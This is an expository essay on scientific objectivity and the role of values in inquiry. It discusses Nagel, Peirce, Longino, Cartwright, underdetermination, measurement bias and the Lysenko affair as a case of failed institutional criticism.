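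A failed prediction is a sign that some assumption is wrong, but it doesn't reveal which one, and people may need decades to find out. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers attributed this to an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again suspected an unknown planet, but this time the error was in Newton's theory.

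### Nagel on the study of society

Ernest Nagel considered whether the argument fails for the social sciences, where people care more about the answers. He accepted that social scientists choose topics they think important, but pointed out that physiologists who study how the body keeps its temperature steady do the same. He also accepted that sociologists' hopes and dislikes often influence their conclusions. He thought this was a practical difficulty, and that nobody could call it bias without being able, at least in principle, to tell facts from values.

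A common remedy is for researchers to declare their values. Nagel approved of this but called it close to "a counsel of perfection", since people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. He put more trust in criticism from scientists with different commitments. He thought such criticism clearly works less well in sociology than in physics, but that it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can know anything reliable about human affairs.

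The political philosopher Leo Strauss objected more radically that a purely factual report on a concentration camp, without the word "cruelty", would read as bitter satire. Nagel answered with his distinction between characterising something and appraising it, which he had illustrated with the anaemic animal. A sociologist who calls a community's attitude to its gods mercenary may only be characterising it. Physicists also characterise and appraise at once when they call a clock inaccurate or a pump inefficient.

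This is a good reply to the claim that values contaminate only sociology, but it helps less when people disagree about the standard itself. Physiologists largely agree on what a normal blood count is, but two sociologists may have quite different ideas of what makes worship mercenary, and watching the worshippers won't settle their disagreement.

Finally, Nagel criticised the view, which he found in the sociologist Karl Mannheim, that a person's social position helps determine the standards by which they judge claims about society. He asked whether this view applies to itself. If it does, people in other social positions can ignore it. If it doesn't, at least one claim about society is objective, and there may be others. He also doubted that social position matters to the claim that two labourers can usually dig a ditch faster than one. The dilemma works against the view that *every* claim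 about society depends on the speaker's position. Someone could still hold that most of the interesting ones do, and Nagel would then need to examine them one by one.

### How far evidence brings people together

Peirce's hope that people will converge can be expressed mathematically. Suppose one geologist thinks the probability of coal under the hill is 0.99 and another thinks it is 0.01. They run independent tests and agree that each result is twice as likely if there is coal as if there isn't. After ten results, the evidence favours coal by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one, and the doubter's probability has risen from 0.01 to about 0.91. After twenty, it is above 0.999.

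But somebody who starts with a probability of exactly 0 will stay there for ever. The geologists also had to agree on what the results meant. Suppose instead that they both start at 0.5, but one thinks each result favours coal by two to one and the other thinks it counts against coal by the same ratio. After the same ten results, the first is at 0.999 and the second at 0.001. The evidence has moved their probabilities apart, and the same could have happened to the people who disagreed about who made the stone tools.

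The geologists could settle this by trying the test on a hill where everyone knows there is coal. That works only if they notice what they disagree about and can test it separately. So inquiry can improve from many starting points, including some very bad ones, but the claim that it can improve from *any* starting point is too strong.

### Errors that nobody measures

Checking an answer against the world exposes a mistake only if someone checks the cases where the answer is wrong. Suppose a dose of a new drug is harmless to men but makes one woman in twenty ill. A trial on 1,000 men will show no harm, and neither will ten more trials on men. The results will all agree, and the researchers will have no sign that the drug makes some women ill.

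Sometimes the error is in the measurement itself. The philosopher Michael Martin describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in which people looked at photographs of strangers and rated how successful each had recently been, from −10 to +10. Some of the experimenters had been led to expect an average of about +5 and others about −5. All the experimenters read out the same instructions, yet the ratings collected by the first group averaged +0.40 and those collected by the second averaged −0.08. The difference is small, but if every experimenter had expected the same result, repeating the study would only have reproduced the error.

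A defender can reply that these errors can still be discovered. Women who take the drug will fall ill, and Rosenthal discovered the effect of expectations by varying them. The researchers could also have claimed only that the dose was safe for men. All this is true, but discovering the errors depends on people such as a doctor who records her patients' sex or a psychologist who suspects his colleagues. Researchers catch more mistakes when a result surprises them, and critics found the societies missing from the hunting survey only because they went back to the sources. So even if every error could be corrected, people's values and expectations would affect which errors they correct first and who suffers in the meantime.

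### Several theories that fit

Suppose the farmer digs beside three posts and finds clay at depths of 1, 2 and 3 metres. She draws a straight line and expects to find it at 4 metres beside the fourth post. But the formula

depth = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

also fits her three results, where *x* is the number of the post and *c* is any number at all, because the extra term is zero at each of the first three posts. If *c* is 1, the clay beside the fourth post is 10 metres down. She can dig there and rule out one of the two, but infinitely many curves will fit four results as well.

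Reality can be coherent and still leave people with several coherent theories. The clay has only one depth at each spot, so at most one complete curve is right, but people may never find out which. In practice, they choose the simplest curve that fits. This preference for simplicity is an epistemic value, and it works well only if the clay doesn't rise and fall too much between posts.

The problem is smaller than it looks. The farmer only has to rule out the curves that somebody has a reason to take seriously, and she can usually dig where those disagree. If two theories agreed about every measurement anyone could make, she couldn't decide between them, but choosing the wrong one would never lead her to dig in the wrong place. The more troublesome cases are those where a measurement could settle the matter but nobody can afford it, or where the evidence has rotted away.

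### A patchwork world

Some philosophers doubt that the world has one order to discover. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argued that the laws of physics hold mainly in special arrangements, such as a well-shielded laboratory apparatus, and that we have little reason to think they govern everything else. She borrowed Otto Neurath's example of a banknote that the wind carries across a square in Vienna. Nobody can work out from physics where it will land, and Cartwright didn't think this was just because the calculation is too hard. John Dupré argued in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that there are many good ways of sorting things into kinds, none more fundamental than all the rest.

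Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), is more cautious. She thinks philosophers shouldn't assume in advance that each natural process has only one correct account, or that all the correct accounts fit together. Her example is the development of an organism. Biologists hold the environment constant to study what genes contribute, and hold genes constant to study what the environment contributes, so each kind of study reveals only one of the two contributions.

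Suppose one botanist sows many varieties of wheat in identical soil and reports that the differences in height are entirely genetic. Another sows one variety in many soils and reports that the differences are entirely due to the soil. Both are right, even though they seem to contradict each other, because they are describing different fields. Many true descriptions can coexist like this, and the coherence argument doesn't require anyone to merge them.

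Longino goes further and suggests that we could accept two "incompatible" models of the same thing if both work well. This doesn't threaten the argument if she only means that nobody can combine them into one model. But if she means that they make contradictory claims about the same plant in the same soil, at least one of them is wrong about that plant.

But if people can explain away any clash by replying that the two sides were answering different questions, a clash is no longer evidence of an error. The best safeguard is to find a case that both accounts cover and see whether they predict the same thing. And if Cartwright is right, a theory that has survived every laboratory test may still be wrong about the banknote, so people have to correct theories separately in each domain.

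Longino also points out that it may make sense to pursue rival approaches whether or not the world is a patchwork. If it is, different approaches will reveal different parts of it. If there is only one correct account, nobody should feel sure of having it until it has held up better than its rivals, and people with different values are more likely to come up with those rivals.

### A hope that inquiry can't prove

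Peirce saw that his argument might look circular. If the scientific method assumes that there are real things, it can't also prove that there are. He gave four replies. First, investigation at least doesn't lead to the conclusion that there are no real things. Second, people who are bothered by two contradictory claims already believe that there is one thing they are both about. Third, everybody uses the method for a great many purposes. Fourth, the method has had "the most wonderful triumphs in the way of settling opinion".

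The second and third replies show only that people believe in a shared reality, and they could all be mistaken. The successes of science are better evidence, but anyone who expects them to continue already assumes that the world is regular. So the assumption looks more like a hope that guides inquiry than a result of it, and Peirce wrote that investigators *assume* they will converge.

Still, such a hope can turn out well or badly in particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early investigators could mark the freezing and boiling points of water, but mercury, air and water thermometers disagreed in between. Nobody could check them against the real temperature without a thermometer already known to be right. So the investigators assumed that a thing has only one temperature at a time, which meant that good thermometers of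 the same type should agree, and air thermometers agreed best. They never proved the assumption, but if thermometers of every type had kept disagreeing, however carefully people made them, the investigators would have had good reason to wonder whether there was any single quantity to measure.

### Whether coherence is a value

Hilary Putnam counted coherence among the values that scientists rely on. If he was right, anyone who uses coherence to protect objectivity from values is relying on a value.

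Like McMullin, Longino separates a theory's internal consistency from its consistency with accepted theories. Hardly anyone objects to requiring internal consistency, but requiring consistency with accepted theories can preserve old mistakes, because a correct new theory will count as inconsistent if it contradicts a popular prejudice. This is one reason some feminist scientists prize novelty. The coherence argument doesn't favour old theories, however, since either may be wrong when a new finding conflicts with an accepted theory.

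Someone willing to believe both that there is coal under the hill and that there isn't could never learn that she was mistaken, because she would count no drilling result as evidence against her beliefs. So anyone who wants to know whether there is coal has to care about consistency. Not everyone wants to know, and Peirce thought it would be impertinent to call a man who avoids the newspaper irrational, because the man never set out to be rational. Coherence is therefore a value that comes with wanting to find things out, but valuing it gives no one a reason to hope that there is coal.

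### Why correction needs institutions

Drilling under the barn will settle the dispute only if the company lets the farmer drill and then changes its map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* traces the idea that knowledge depends on criticism between people back to John Stuart Mill, Peirce and Popper. Longino turned it into four norms for a scientific community:

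- There must be public forums where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- The community must respond to criticism, so that its beliefs change over time. Tolerating critics isn't enough.
- There must be publicly recognised standards that critics can appeal to, and these must be open to criticism too.
- Members must have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from political or economic power.

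Rolin (2021) classes these among ideals for communities and institutions rather than rules for individual scientists. An honest toxicologist, for example, can still work in a field whose members ignore their critics.

The last norm is the hardest to apply. Longino says it doesn't give everyone equal authority on every subject regardless of training, and she later called it "tempered" equality. But somebody has to decide how much training is enough, and the people deciding may be the ones being criticised. Longino also wants critics from outside the community to catch assumptions that every member shares, but the right critics may live far away or not have been born yet.

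### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

In the 1920s, Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. Their leader, Nikolai Vavilov, had collected seeds in about fifty countries, hoping to breed crops that would end hunger. Trofim Lysenko was a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), he made his name by chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed this would greatly increase yields and believed the plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

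In November 1929, several experts called the technique promising but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered its immediate use. Stalin's forced collectivisation had caused a crisis in farming, and a famine in 1932–33 killed about six million people. Lysenko promised new varieties in two or three years, compared with the four or five that geneticists promised.

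By 1935 it was clear that chilling seeds took far too much work and could even stop them from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. As with Uranus and Mercury, a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong, and people with enough power can always blame sabotage.

The authorities removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy in 1935, and Lysenko got the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the academy's 52 members. They arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

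Some biologists went on criticising Lysenko after the war. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* describes how Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Party's science section, attacked him in April 1948 for trying to suppress other approaches. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

That summer, from 31 July to 7 August, about 700 people attended a meeting of the academy in Moscow. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and the meeting looked like the sort of forum that Longino recommends. But Lysenko began his closing remarks by announcing that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and the audience rose and applauded (Lysenko 1948, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*).

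Lysenko then answered a critic with evidence, much as a scientist ordinarily would. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii had doubted that grafting one tomato plant onto another could change its heredity, and suspected that stray pollen was responsible. Lysenko showed him some of the fruit and argued that its colour didn't fit that explanation. He said that six of the offspring had leaves of a new shape, but not how many plants he had grown. He also mocked geneticists for reducing biology to "bare statistics", though statistics were needed to tell whether six was a surprising number. In a free discussion, Zhukovskii could have asked another laboratory to repeat the experiment with the flowers covered to keep out stray pollen, but after the announcement, questioning the result meant questioning the Central Committee.

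The government dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted at once, and four more did so later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him. Lysenko had promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, about twenty times the usual amount, but it never yielded that much.

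Soviet genetics recovered slowly, with a great deal of help from physicists. Party ideologists had planned to condemn relativity and quantum physics too, but the state needed nuclear weapons. Peirce had predicted something like this when he wrote that no institution can control opinion on every subject. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko's domination of biology, including leading physicists and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes. In 1956–57, genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History dates the end of the ban on genetic research to the mid-1960s, which must be too late for these laboratories. But genetics didn't fully return to teaching until Nikita Khrushchev, who also backed Lysenko, fell from power in October 1964.

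Defenders of the value-free ideal see the Lysenko affair as a warning against letting politics into science. Longino's norms suggest that the trouble was the lack of effective criticism. There is evidence for both views. The American geneticist Hermann Muller was a committed communist and one of Lysenko's fiercest opponents, so communist values didn't force anyone to accept Lysenko's claims. But as Borinskaya and colleagues report, the British geneticist J.B.S. Haldane's communism kept him from speaking out strongly for a time. Some left-wing scientists in Japan, where geneticists didn't face arrest, thought Lysenko's biology was the latest science. Values seem to have made people slower to recognize the error, and terror kept those who did from correcting it.

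The affair is also awkward for Longino's fourth norm, equal authority, because Lysenko could have cited it in his own favour. He was an outsider of humble birth, his supporters complained that geneticists had oppressed them, and the state wanted workers and peasants to replace the old intellectuals. But he couldn't have met her third norm, since he rejected the statistical standards by which other biologists would have judged him.

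### Other kinds of objectivity

People also use "objective" in other senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Heather Douglas's view that the concept is "irreducibly complex", with separate meanings for how people interact with the world, how individuals reason, and how groups reach agreement. One familiar meaning is detachment, which for Douglas means not treating a wish as evidence. Detachment is worth having, but it isn't the same as being open to correction. Kepler was not detached about the harmony of the heavens, yet he changed his mind when observations of Mars contradicted him. A completely detached pathologist could misread slides for her whole career if nobody checked her readings.

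Agreement between independent methods is closer to correctability. In the 1970s, physicists argued about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. The sociologist Harry Collins saw the dispute as circular, because physicists needed to know the right result to tell whether a detector worked, but needed a working detector to know the right result. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that people can calibrate a detector and rule out other causes. In September 2015, two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart recorded the same signal within a hundredth of a second, and a local disturbance such as a passing lorry could hardly have affected both. Such agreement is much weaker evidence if the methods might share a fault. Air thermometers agreed with one another, but this didn't prove that they showed the true temperature.

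The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks these meanings of objectivity all involve protection against human failings, such as illusions and biases. On her account, we call a result unobjective only when people were at fault, not when the equipment was broken. Correctability has the advantage of covering both kinds of error, but the correction may come too late. A farm manager who had to decide in 1931 whether to chill his seed was not helped by biologists being free to discuss the question openly by the mid-1960s.
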